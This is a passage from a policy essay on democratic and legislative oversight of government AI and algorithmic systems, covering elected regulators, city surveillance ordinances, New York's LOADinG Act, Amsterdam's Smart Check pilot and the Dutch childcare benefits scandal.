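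The politician's incentive to try harder falls by about 29%, because the election now depends more on how able he turns out to be, which effort can't change. Alesina and Tabellini conclude that bureaucrats suit technical tasks where ability matters more than effort. They admit that real governments don't always follow this rule. Foreign policy is also difficult, for example, but politicians usually run it.

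This argument relies on a profession that can judge the work independently. Central bankers have one, but many of the best-informed peers of an official overseeing a government's AI systems may work for companies that sell such systems. One of those companies could also be the official's next employer. The abstract of the longer working paper version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* lists politicians as the better choice when small but powerful interests have little at stake. This implies that powerful vendors are a reason to prefer bureaucrats, but surely only if the bureaucrats do not hope to work for those vendors.

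Alesina and Tabellini treat decisions about who gets what as a separate case. A politician who needs two votes out of three can divide a budget between two voters and give the third nothing. A bureaucrat told to divide it equally is safer for all three, provided the instruction is clear and he follows it. If he can divide the money however he likes, voters who dislike risk may prefer the politician, who at least has to satisfy a majority. India has shared revenue among its states through both an independent commission and political channels, and Alesina and Tabellini cite a study by Stuti Khemani which found that the commission's transfers fitted fairness goals better.

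A legislature could therefore safely let an agency decide how false suspicion is distributed if it had first defined a fair distribution, but it may prefer not to define one. Fox and Jordan, in *Delegation and accountability*, identify conditions under which handing a decision to an expert gives politicians plausible deniability. A fraud threshold seems well suited to this, because a minister can call it a technical setting and blame the agency when it goes wrong.

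### Electing the people who regulate electricity

Some US states elect the commissioners who set electricity prices, while in most of the others the governor appoints them. Fourteen states elected them in 1960 and eleven did in 1997. The number was still eleven in September 2020, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Should Governors or Voters Select Utility Commissioners?* (2020).

*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley 2002) explains a theory, developed by Besley and Stephen Coate, of why it matters whether voters elect regulators directly or elect a governor who appoints them. People choosing a governor have one vote to cover schools, taxes, crime and every other issue, and few base it on electricity regulation. A governor can therefore favour the utility, which cares a great deal about regulation, without losing many votes. When commissioners have their own election, regulation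 is the main issue, and a candidate gains by siding with consumers.

Early studies found little sign of this. Boyes and McDowell (1989) noted in *The selection of public utility commissioners* that many studies had found no difference in rates between the two systems. Besley and Coate used better data, following about forty states that had kept the same system from 1960 to 1997. They found that households in states with elected commissioners paid around $60 less a year for electricity, in 1992 prices. Those states also passed on less of any change in costs to customers.

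Besley reviews other evidence that supports the same conclusion. Telephone rates were lower in states with elected commissioners, and electric utilities there had worse bond ratings, as one would expect if regulators had held down their profits. The master's thesis *Do elections prevent regulatory capture?* also reports some evidence, from electricity and gas, that elected commissioners favour consumers.

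But states choose whether to elect their regulators, so a state with consumer-minded politics might have both elections and low prices without one causing the other. *Dependent Controllers and Regulation Policies* (Guerriero, 2006) allowed for this and found that electing administrative law judges still seemed to matter but electing regulators did not. Later research has linked elected regulators to lower prices even after a similar correction. An effect on prices seems more likely than not, but its size is uncertain.

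Lower prices may also mean less reliable service. Besley and Coate found more power interruptions in states with elected regulators, which Besley treats as suggestive evidence that utilities there invested less. This is close to what Maskin and Tirole would predict. A household sees its bill every month but may take years to notice that a utility has spent too little on its network, and even then few people would know which commissioner to blame.

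### Georgia's commission and the Dutch water boards

In November 2025, Georgia voters removed two Republican members of the state's Public Service Commission and elected two Democrats, Alicia Johnson and Peter Hubbard, by wide margins. Electricity bills dominated the campaign, after the commission approved a series of rate increases for Georgia Power. The commission races were the only statewide partisan contests on the ballot, so voters could vote on electricity without having to weigh it against other issues. But Democrats also did well in other states that day, and some Georgia voters were probably choosing a party rather than voting on electricity.

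The election also showed how slowly this kind of control can work. A lawsuit over the state's method of electing commissioners had kept the seats off the ballot for years. In December, before the winners took office, the old commission approved a huge expansion of Georgia Power's generating capacity, largely to supply data centres. The new members have two votes out of five, and they can't easily reverse a decision to build power plants.

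Dutch water boards are a much older example of electing people to do technical work. The 21 boards maintain dikes, manage water levels and treat sewage, and they raise their own taxes. Residents elect most of the members every four years, while farmers and managers of nature reserves have a few guaranteed seats. National law sets the safety standards for the main flood defences, and the boards employ engineers to meet them.

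The elected members still have to make value judgments. Farmers often want the water level low enough for their fields to carry heavy machinery, but a higher level protects peat soil and the wooden foundations of old houses. Engineers can predict the effects of each level, but they have no special authority to decide whose property should suffer.

Getting people to vote for the Dutch water boards is difficult. In 2008, when the boards held a separate election by post, only about a quarter of eligible voters took part. Turnout passed 40% in 2015, when the vote moved to the same day as provincial elections, but the change probably also brought in more voters who were thinking about national parties rather than water.

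### What an elected AI board would gain and lose

A state could apply the same idea to AI-assisted administration by electing a board of, say, five people to approve high-impact systems and set limits on their errors. The main gain, which Besley describes, would be that the election could focus almost entirely on these systems. Few people choose a president or a member of parliament because of a fraud-detection model. Voters would also know whom to blame for a bad limit, as long as the minister could not overrule the board and then blame it.

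However, the comparison with electricity is weaker than it looks. Nearly every household pays for electricity, so a commissioner who wants votes has a reason to protect nearly everybody. A benefits system wrongly flags a small group of people, and many voters would never meet one of them. A candidate could win by promising to be tough on fraud, and the board would then concentrate on the errors that most voters notice.

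Campaigning could itself lead to worse decisions. Maskin and Tirole consider candidates who must keep their promises. If there are enough candidates and they promise only what they believe in, voters can work out the right answer from what most of them say. If candidates will promise anything to win, they pander on the second decision as well as the first. A board member who had promised a fixed threshold before seeing any estimates would have to apply it whatever the estimates showed.

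An elected board might also know less than an appointed one. In states that elect utility commissioners, more of them come straight from elected office, without professional experience of regulation or the industry. The board could hire staff, but as in the model, members who can win elections without reading the staff's reports have less reason to read them. Companies that sell software to the government would also have an interest in paying for campaigns.

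An elected board seems a poor choice for fraud screening and a better one for systems that affect almost everyone, such as those for tax returns or hospital waiting lists. The board would still need an appointed auditor to publish error rates on a fixed schedule, and courts to protect people who lack the votes to win elections. For benefits, the legislature is probably a better choice to set the limits. Legislators also pander to voters, but they have to find the money when a scheme like Robodebt ends in repayments.

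### Values for voters, means for experts

A popular proposal is to split each decision, so that voters or their representatives choose the goals and experts work out how to reach them. Alesina and Tabellini give the example of British monetary policy, in which politicians choose an inflation target and the Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. For a fraud-detection system, the target could be a limit on wrongful flags per extra fraud caught, and the agency would look for the model and threshold that catch the most fraud within that limit.

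The proposal fits both formal models quite well. Voters are likely to judge questions of value better, while experts have the knowledge and professional incentives to get the technical part right. The proposal is also attractive in practice because, according to *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025), many decisions about AI concern effects on society that anyone can understand, and so are less technical than people assume.

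The main objection is that facts and values do not separate cleanly. Even the Bank of England's inflation target leaves the experts with a value choice about how many job losses to accept in order to reach it sooner. When inflation is too high, the Bank can bring it down quickly and risk more unemployment, or bring it down slowly and let high inflation last longer.

Values also affect what experts report as fact. A statistician who estimates missed fraud from a sample may get a wide range. If she has to give the legislature one figure, her choice will depend on whether she thinks it worse to overstate fraud or to understate it. Philosophers of science call this inductive risk. Even if she reports the whole range, she will already have decided how large a sample to pay for and how sure to be before calling a case fraud.

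In summarizing the case for expert leadership, Ter-Minassian writes that epidemiological expertise necessarily took precedence over public opinion when governments imposed lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent. But the decision to close schools also depended on how much children's education mattered compared with the health of older people, and epidemiologists have no special expertise in that judgment.

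People also often don't know what they value until they see what is possible. Someone who says that no innocent person should ever come under suspicion may change her mind when she learns that this would mean checking no claims at all.

These are good reasons not to have voters state their values only once, but weaker reasons to abandon the division. Even without a perfect line between facts and values, a legislature can see that ten wrongful flags per fraud is a different policy from two. But it needs a way to exchange questions with the agency. The agency would explain the consequences of each limit, the legislature would choose, and the agency would have to return if the estimates changed or if it found a value choice hidden in the data. This would take longer than setting a target once, and it would work only if agency staff recognised value choices when they came across them.

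### Three majorities that cannot all get their way

Even if the estimates are perfect and the agency is honest, voters may want things they cannot all have at once. For example, three groups of equal size might vote on three demands for a fraud system: it should catch most fraud, it should flag few innocent people, and the government should collect no more data about claimants.

| | Catch most fraud | Flag few innocent people | Collect no more data |
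|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Group 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Group 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Passes, two to one | Passes, two to one | Passes, two to one |

Each group's position is reasonable. Group 1 would let the agency see bank records to tell fraud from honest mistakes. Group 2 objects to that intrusion and would accept more false suspicion, while Group 3 would rather let some fraud go uncaught. But if, as in the earlier example, the agency can't catch most fraud with its current data without flagging thousands of innocent people, the public has voted for a system that nobody can build.

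The agency will have to break one of the three promises, and whichever it breaks, it can cite majorities for the other two. If voters approved each promise in a different year, they might never notice the conflict. The analyst who sets the threshold would then make the value choice that voters thought they had made.

Having people vote on complete packages that the agency could deliver may not produce a clear winner either. The three possible packages are to collect more data, flag more innocent people, or miss more fraud. Suppose the groups rank them as follows.

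| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | More data | More innocent people flagged | More fraud missed |
| Group 2 | More innocent people flagged | More fraud missed | More data |
| Group 3 | More fraud missed | More data | More innocent people flagged |

In a vote between two packages, the one with more data beats the one that flags more innocent people, with the support of Groups 1 and 3. The package that flags more innocent people beats the one that misses more fraud, which in turn beats the one with more data. Every package therefore loses to another by two to one. If the legislature holds two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining package, the package that enters last always wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result.

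There would be no cycle if Group 2 disliked missed fraud more than data collection and swapped its last two choices. The more-data package would then beat both of the others and have a good claim to be what the public wanted. Maskin and Tirole's model is hard to apply without such a winner, because it assumes that one option is the popular one and that an official either shares the public's aims or doesn't. In the cycle above, an official could choose any of the three packages and truthfully say that two thirds of voters preferred it to one of the others.

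Voting on packages is still better than voting on separate demands because it makes people face the trade-off, but it gives a good deal of power to whoever draws up the list. An agency that wanted bank records could leave out the package that uses less data but misses more fraud, or describe it as impractical, and a package that uses more data would then win. Legislators would need someone outside the agency to tell them whether a missing package was feasible.

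## Elected approval before a system is used

Elected representatives have the most control over an AI system before an agency starts using it. At that point nobody has signed a contract or let the old staff go, so the system is still easy to refuse. Since the mid-2010s, a number of US cities have passed surveillance ordinances, which forbid city departments to acquire surveillance technology until the council has voted on it. The drafters mostly had police equipment in mind, such as cameras and drones. But much of that equipment now runs on AI, so the ordinances are a fairly long trial of what happens when politicians must approve a system in advance.

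### From request to renewal

Oakland, California, passed one of the more thorough ordinances in 2018. Its police must notify the Privacy Advisory Commission, a group of residents appointed by the mayor and council members, before they apply for a grant to buy, for example, cameras that read number plates. The early notice is useful because refusing the cameras can look wasteful once the police have a grant to pay for them.

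The police then write an impact report and a use policy. The impact report covers how the cameras work, where they would go, what they cost, how they might affect civil liberties, and what the alternatives are. The use policy sets out who may search the data and for what purposes, how long the police keep it, and who else can see it. The commission discusses both documents in public and advises the council to adopt, change or reject the policy. If it gives no advice within 90 days, the police can go to the council anyway.

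Residents can speak at the council's hearing before the members vote. The council may approve the cameras only if it concludes that the benefits outweigh the costs, that the policy protects civil liberties, and that no cheaper or less intrusive option would work as well. The use policy then binds the police, who must report every year on how they used the cameras, who they shared data with and the total cost. After reading the report, the council can continue the approval, change the policy or end the use of the cameras.

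Seattle and San Francisco follow roughly the same steps with different reviewers. In Seattle, a working group drawn largely from community organisations adds its own civil liberties assessment to the department's report. In San Francisco, the first review is done by a committee of mostly city officials, who may be less inclined to embarrass a colleague.

Renewal is usually the weakest step, because an approval generally lasts until the council withdraws it. If the approval has an expiry date, the department has to win a second vote to keep using the system. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's council, set an expiry date in 2022 when it let police watch live video from privately owned cameras for a 15-month trial.

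An impact report can also narrow the debate, because the council ends up discussing safeguards for a system that the department has already chosen. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues in *Beyond Individual Accountability* that the public should have a say in whether AI should be used at all in an area such as child protection. He also accepts that democratic decisions require a lot of resources and that governments run thousands of algorithms, many of them unimportant. Somebody therefore has to choose which systems should go to a vote, and if the agency chooses, it can leave out systems that might cause it trouble.

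### How often councils refuse

Nobody seems to have counted how often councils in different cities refuse or amend these requests. Researchers have concentrated on what the ordinances contain and how officials follow them. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Young, Katell and Krafft studied Seattle's ordinance and surveyed five other cities. They found notable cases in which government employees did not realise that a surveillance technology relied on algorithms or machine learning, which would make it hard for a council to ask about a model's error rate.

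A low refusal rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a police department considers 20 technologies, drops five because the council would never accept them, and tightens the rules for ten more before the hearing. If the council approves the remaining 15, its refusal rate is zero, although it has influenced 15 of the 20 decisions. A council that approved all 15 without reading the reports would have the same refusal rate. Comparing each department's first draft with the policy the council finally approved would reveal much more about the council's influence.

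Councils do overrule their advisers. In 2024, Seattle's council approved street cameras for the police, and software to combine live information, despite objections from the city's surveillance working group. That isn't necessarily a failure of control, since voters elected the council and not the working group. But it does mean that the amount of protection the procedure provides depends on what the council wants.

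### San Francisco votes for looser rules

Voters can also remove a requirement for prior approval. In March 2024, about 54% of those voting in San Francisco approved Proposition E, which Mayor London Breed had put on the ballot. Previously, the police needed the Board of Supervisors to approve a policy before they could use a new surveillance technology. Now they can start using it immediately and have a year to submit a policy. They can continue after that year unless the board passes an ordinance disapproving the policy.

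The change in the default matters more than the year's delay. Under the old rule, the police needed six of the board's 11 votes to start using a technology. Now their opponents need six votes to stop them, or eight if the mayor vetoes the ordinance. If the board does not act because it is divided, busy or nervous about looking soft on crime, the police can now use a new technology, which the old rule would have prevented.

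By the time the supervisors vote, the police will also be able to cite a year of arrests. They are less likely to mention the people officers stopped because of the technology's errors. But a year of use can provide better evidence than an impact report written in advance, so the supervisors could make a better decision if someone outside the department collected that evidence.

It is hard to know how many people voted for this change in particular, because Proposition E also loosened the rules on police car chases and drones and reduced the paperwork officers do after using force. Voters could only accept or reject the whole package, so someone who wanted looser rules on car chases also had to accept less oversight of surveillance.

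### Votes on licence-plate readers

In 2025 and 2026, councils across the United States voted on automated licence-plate readers. These cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and checks them against lists of wanted vehicles. Police can also search the stored records to see where a car has been. The largest supplier, Flock Safety, lets police forces share their records, and many residents objected when they learned that local police had run searches to help federal immigration officers.

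In May 2025, Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's Flock contract that would have cost about $666,000. The mayor's administration then extended the contract for $498,500, just under the $500,000 at which contracts need the council's approval. A price limit is a poor way to decide which AI systems should go to a vote, because cheap software can affect many people and a vendor can offer a discount or a free trial to stay under the limit.

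In December 2025, Oakland's council approved a Flock contract by seven votes to one, against the recommendation of its privacy commission, and attached conditions about sharing the data. In January 2026, Santa Cruz, also in California, voted six to one to end its contract. The two councils were considering much the same product and had heard much the same objections. They disagreed largely about how much a chance of solving more crimes was worth, which is the kind of question elected politicians are supposed to settle.

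Outside funding can weaken local approval. New York State pays for plate readers and other police technology through a grant programme that received $75 million in new funding in 2026, so the equipment seems almost free to local councils. According to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026), the state agency that runs the programme does not track how recipients use AI. State legislators therefore cannot list the systems they have financed.

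### New York's vanishing impact assessments

New York tried to extend advance scrutiny beyond police equipment. The original bill, the New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023), covered software that helps decide who receives public benefits. It would have required an agency to keep a trained person in charge who could change any decision. The agency would also have had to test the system for accuracy and bias, and send the resulting impact assessment to the governor and the leaders of both legislative chambers at least 30 days before using the system. If an assessment found biased outcomes, the agency would have had to stop using the system.

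The bill did not require legislative approval, but 30 days would have given legislators time to hold a hearing or threaten an agency's budget. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2024. Two months later, before the main provisions took effect, she signed an amendment that removed the impact assessments and the human review.

In June 2025 the legislature passed a bill that restored impact assessments and extended them to local government, by 143 votes to 2 in the Assembly and 59 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *NY S07599* (2025). Hochul signed it that December. In February 2026 another amendment repealed the assessments, again before they had bound any agency.

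New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it. The Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* estimates that Governor Hochul has done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her. The governor and legislative leaders negotiate the terms in private, so voters can see that 202 legislators supported impact assessments and that the assessments were removed, but not who agreed to remove them or why. The bill's sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, told New York Focus that Hochul had weakened the transparency provisions.

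The remaining provisions mostly create an inventory. State agencies must tell the Office of Information Technology Services about AI systems that may "directly impact the public", including those that meaningfully influence decisions about benefits, policing or child welfare. *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 103-E*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires the office to publish the list each 30 December and send a copy to the governor and the two legislative leaders. The office may withhold information for security reasons or under the exemptions in the state's public records law. Like the federal inventory, the list excludes simple hand-coded rules.

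Agencies must separately publish the tools they use for decisions about their own employees, such as hiring and promotion. The amending act (New York State Senate, 2026) extends this duty to local governments and public universities, but only "to the extent feasible". A claimant like Ana therefore has less information about the software used to decide her claim than the caseworker has about the software used in his promotion.

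Only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported anything for the first inventory, published in December 2025. Together they listed 19 programs, including Google Translate and companion robots for lonely older people. The motor vehicles department left out the facial recognition it has used to detect fraud since 2010, and the State Police did not appear in the inventory. The director of the technology office, Dru Rai, told legislators in February 2026 that the list was probably "smaller than it should be".

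That exchange took place at a budget hearing, one of the few places where legislators can use the inventory. They can question officials about an entry, ask why a known system is missing, refuse funding or pass a new law. They can't use the inventory to stop a system, and they usually see it after the agency has started using the system. When Gonzalez asked Rai how his office was managing the risks of software used in hiring that is the subject of a lawsuit, he replied that the agency using it was responsible. In June 2026 his office also dropped a rule that had required some agencies to assess risks jointly with it.

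The law's job protections have done better. An agency may not use AI to displace its employees or take over their current duties. Successive amendments have extended this rule to nearly every public employer in the state, although it expires in July 2028. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, concludes that New York has turned an accountability law into a job-protection law, and that public services will be slower and more expensive as a result. Its description of the law is probably right. But the protections also keep caseworkers who could process claims by hand if a model failed, so they may reduce the dependency that worries Wuttke and colleagues. Whether that is worth the lost efficiency depends on the system, and the law does not distinguish between systems.

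### How Amsterdam tested and stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam's Smart Check received much more scrutiny than the New York law now requires. Caseworkers in the city decide which welfare applications look suspicious enough to investigate. More than half of those investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to make the selection instead. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors, saving €2.4 million a year and sparing up to 125 people from debt collection.

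The city trained the model on 3,400 earlier investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its workings were fairly easy to inspect. When journalists later asked for the code and documents, the city handed them over at once. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* contrasts this with the months or years of stonewalling they had met elsewhere.

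The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, an advisory committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients' interests, opposed it. After officials presented the plan in autumn 2021, the council's criticisms led them to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the council told the city to abandon the experiment because the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

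The 3% figure slightly understates the city's case, because the model looked for serious errors as well as fraud. But the Participation Council's objection was about whether the city should give every applicant a risk score to find a few wrongdoers. Better software could not have answered that objection, because it concerned a value choice. Neither Deloitte nor the Participation Council, which could only advise, had any special authority to make that choice, and the city went ahead.

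The first bias test followed in May 2022. Officials had decided that a fair model would wrongly flag people from different groups at similar rates. The model was badly unfair by that standard. Applicants of non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Western applicants to be wrongly flagged, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

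To correct the model, the team gave less weight in training to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made significant errors, and more weight to similar cases involving Western applicants. In tests, the new version wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally often.

The balance did not last when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that some biases remained, including one against women. The model was also no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for welfare, ended the pilot. He answered to the elected city council, so voters could trace the decision to him.

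If councillors had voted only once, before the pilot, they would have relied on the encouraging test results, and even those who read every page could reasonably have voted yes. It would have been better to vote twice, first on a limited pilot and then on its results. The City of Amsterdam had promised in its entry in the Dutch algorithm register to decide after the pilot whether the new method was better for residents. It could easily keep that promise because its caseworkers were still doing the job.

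Unlike Amsterdam's approach to Smart Check, New York's original rule required an agency to stop using any system that an assessment found to be biased, regardless of how biased the existing staff were. That rule is simple to enforce, but it could leave claimants with caseworkers who treat them worse than the system would. Amsterdam's comparison of the system with its own staff is a better basis for a decision, provided that the city also acts to reduce bias among the staff.

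### When the approved system changes

Even two votes cover only the versions of a system that councillors have seen. Vendors retrain models, agencies connect new databases, and sometimes a single setting changes who can use a system. In Mountain View, California, the police discovered that federal agencies had searched the city's licence-plate data through a nationwide setting that the city had never approved. The council ended its contract with Flock in February 2026. Seattle's ordinance requires departments to bring material changes back to the council, and the city's police did so in 2024 when they wanted plate readers on their whole patrol fleet.

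Caputo proposes something similar for US federal agencies, as part of his way out of the capability-accountability trap. An agency that relies on an AI system to make rules or decide cases would keep a "Model and System Dossier". It would record:

- what the system does, and whether staff who review its output ever actually overrule it
- where its data came from and what is missing
- how well it performs for different groups, and how it fails under deliberate attack
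- how the agency will notice if its performance declines
- who is responsible for it, and what the vendor refuses to disclose
- every change to the system, with the reasons

The dossier would be shorter for a system that sorts post than for one that recommends refusing disability benefits. It would also form part of the official record, so someone challenging a decision could point to a missing test. The most useful page for a legislator might be the one recording how the agency chose the error rates it tolerates. Caputo wants agencies to record this because otherwise officials can hide a political choice inside a technical system, a practice he calls "value laundering".

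A second rule would require new procedural steps after a "material model change", which means an update that significantly affects outcomes, the system's reasoning or the people it affects. Suppose a legislature approves a model that flags 3,000 of 100,000 claims, including 600 from single parents. After an update, the model still flags 3,000 claims in total, but 1,200 are from single parents. Under Caputo's test, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects.

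He is less clear about how much procedure should follow. In one passage he asks for something lighter than the full process of publishing a draft rule and inviting comments. In another he argues that an update which changes the standard the agency applies in effect amends its rule, so the ordinary process for amending rules should apply. Presumably he means the fuller process for bigger changes. The agency also decides first whether a change is material, and it has an incentive to say no. A legislature could reduce this problem by having an outside auditor run the old and new versions on the same sample of claims, and by setting in advance how many changed results would require another vote on the system.

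### Trusting the audit

Courts have often deferred to agencies because of their expertise. Caputo's third proposal, "deference to audit", would have courts ask instead whether the agency had kept its dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that the system met the required standards. If so, the court would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. A claimant could still win by showing a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not by arguing that AI is untrustworthy in general.

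The audits would come from units inside each agency, from outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, and from a central reviewer for the systems with the greatest impact. Internal auditors are the cheapest but may miss the same problems as their colleagues. Congress could set the audit standards, which would give elected politicians some control over thousands of systems without a vote on each.

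Smart Check is a good test of deference to audit. Before the pilot, the city had documented the model, tested it for bias, corrected it and obtained outside approval. A court that deferred to audits would probably have presumed that the system was reasonable, and the presumption would have been wrong. Checking the results on real applications revealed the problem. An audit regime therefore needs to give much more weight to a system's performance in use than to its paperwork, and the presumption should lapse if the agency stops measuring that performance.

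When a court finds a flaw in a system, it has to decide what happens to the decisions already made with it. Cancelling them all could leave millions of people, including many the flaw never affected, waiting while an overwhelmed agency starts again. Caputo suggests that courts will often do better to leave the decisions in place while the agency repairs the system, or to order one specific correction. Cancelling the decisions may be necessary if the system routinely refused eligible people. If a vendor claims its model is a trade secret, the judge and the challenger's experts could examine it confidentially. Caputo argues that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions about people's rights.

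### Why Congress can't just veto a system

A law that let agencies adopt AI systems unless one chamber of the legislature objected would create a legislative veto. Congress wrote such vetoes into many statutes during the twentieth century, but the Supreme Court struck them down in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. The House of Representatives reversed that decision under a law that let either chamber of Congress do so.

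The Court held that this was unconstitutional. By changing Chadha's legal rights, the House had in effect legislated, and the Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and go to the president for signature or veto. A statute that let the Senate alone, or a committee, switch off a benefits agency's fraud model would almost certainly fail for the same reason.

Congress can still pass an ordinary law against a system, or use the faster procedure in the Congressional Review Act of 1996 to overturn an agency's rule. But the president can veto either, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, so a president who wanted to keep a system would need the support of only 34 of the 100 senators. The president now has more control over the agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*, so the president's own officials will often have chosen the system that Congress wants to stop.

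Congress could avoid this by passing a statute that forbids agencies to use a certain kind of system until Congress approves it by law. Either chamber could then block the system by doing nothing. Congress would struggle with the workload, however, because federal agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025, while Congress passed fewer than 300 laws of any kind in 2023 and 2024 combined. It could realistically approve categories of systems, with limits on their errors, but not individual models and their updates.

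A waiting period is more modest and raises no such constitutional problem. The agency sends its assessment to the legislature and waits before using the system, as New York's original act would have required. Legislators who object then have time to use their ordinary powers. This works best when they control something the agency wants soon, such as next year's budget.

*Chadha* interprets the federal constitution's rules for Congress, so states can set their own. Several state courts have rejected legislative vetoes on similar grounds, but New Jersey amended its constitution in 1992 to let its legislature invalidate agency rules. City councils have even more freedom, and many already approve contracts and budgets line by line, so voting on a camera network is a small extension of their regular work.

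## Elected scrutiny after a system has done harm

Agencies adopt most AI systems without a vote, and even an approved system can go wrong in ways nobody predicted. Legislators then have to find out about the harm. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways of doing this, called police patrols and fire alarms.

In police-patrol oversight, legislators inspect an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. A committee might ask auditors to check 500 randomly chosen refused claims, for example. In fire-alarm oversight, legislators give other people ways to discover and report problems, such as a right of appeal, access to documents or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints against the government). The legislators step in when somebody complains.

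McCubbins and Schwartz argued that members of Congress sensibly prefer "fire alarms", which rely on complaints, to "police patrols", which rely on routine inspections. Inspections take up a member's time on files that are mostly in order, and few voters thank her for it. A complaint comes from somebody who wants help and has already found the problem. On this view, a legislature that holds few inspections may still have its agencies under control. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, noted that scholars had tended to assume either that experts would always mislead legislators or that oversight would be enough. Fire-alarm oversight works only if someone complains and legislators believe that person.

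### Why automated errors raise few alarms

Suppose a benefits system wrongly charges 20,000 people with debts, and one in 20 of them writes to a member of parliament. In a chamber of 150, each member receives about seven such letters a year. So few letters look like ordinary administrative mistakes, and the member's staff will probably resolve several of the cases without realising that all 1,000 letters have the same cause.

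One in 20 may also be an optimistic estimate. Someone who gets an official letter demanding an exact sum may assume that the computer is right and that she made a mistake on a form. Some errors show up only across many cases. Ana, the housing claimant, might learn that the software flagged her, but not that it flagged people of her nationality twice as often as others. People the system overpays have no reason to complain.

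Fraud systems have a further problem, because the people who would report the harm are the ones accused of dishonesty. A politician who has promised to be tough on cheats then has a reason not to believe them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Since 2005, the Dutch tax authority has paid parents an allowance towards childcare. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves. In the early years the authority checked claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later. If it found a mistake, it could reclaim the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and failed to pay the last €300 of her own share could owe the full €10,000. Officials called this the "all or nothing" approach.

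According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a committee of inquiry, the law did not explicitly require the tax authority to reclaim the whole childcare allowance. In 2009 the government's own lawyer, the State Advocate, advised the authority that it could reduce the allowance instead and should judge each case on its merits. But he also called the strict reading "arguable", and the authority chose it. The highest administrative court, the Council of State, let that choice stand until October 2019.

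In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had claimed Dutch benefits using fake addresses, and ministers promised a crackdown. The authority stepped up its use of a risk model trained on past correct and incorrect applications. The model used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, to pick out suspicious applications for officials to check by hand. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority concluded that the model had involved discriminatory processing from at least March 2016 to October 2018.

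Both the model and officials' own decisions caused harm in the scandal, although people often blame the algorithm alone. Officials used the model to choose whom to check, then applied the all-or-nothing rule to whatever they found. They also chose many of the victims without the model. A special team investigated childcare organisations it suspected of fraud, and the authority stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used them. Officials assumed, without supporting figures, that about 80% of the parents in such a group were in the wrong.

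Parents who couldn't repay could normally ask for affordable instalments, unless officials thought they had acted with malice or gross negligence. Between 2012 and 2019, officials applied that label to 25,000 to 35,000 people. In a later random check, the label was unjustified by present-day criteria in 94% of cases.

In early 2021, DutchNews (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people had been labelled as fraudsters and that some had lost jobs, marriages and homes. The count grew as more parents applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 as victims. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024) adds that hundreds of children lost their homes with their parents as a result.

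| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman reports on 232 families in a case known as CAF 11 and recommends compensation |
| September 2017 | Members of parliament (MPs) ask whether parents suffered unnecessarily, and the responsible junior minister, Eric Wiebes, replies that there is no evidence of it |
| May 2018 | MPs ask about the malice label and get a general answer |
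| June 2019 | Wiebes's successor, Menno Snel, learns that the CAF 11 investigation had no sound basis |
| October 2019 | The Council of State abandons the all-or-nothing approach |
| November 2019 | Snel suspends forced repayments, at the insistence of the House |
| December 2019 | Snel resigns, and 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents receive compensation |
| December 2020 | The committee of inquiry reports |
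| January 2021 | The whole cabinet resigns |
| February 2024 | A second, broader inquiry reports |

### What Dutch MPs did not get to see

Five months before the Ombudsman reported, Sandra Palmen, a legal specialist at the tax authority, told her managers in a memo that the authority had made errors in the CAF 11 case and should compensate the parents. They did not follow her advice, and nobody told Wiebes about it. This partly explains his answer to parliament that September, which he later described to the committee as "idiotic".

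When MPs eventually asked for the memo, the cabinet left out the most important parts. It usually justified such refusals by saying that officials must be able to give personal opinions in private. MPs received the whole memo only after somebody had read out the legal advice at a public hearing.

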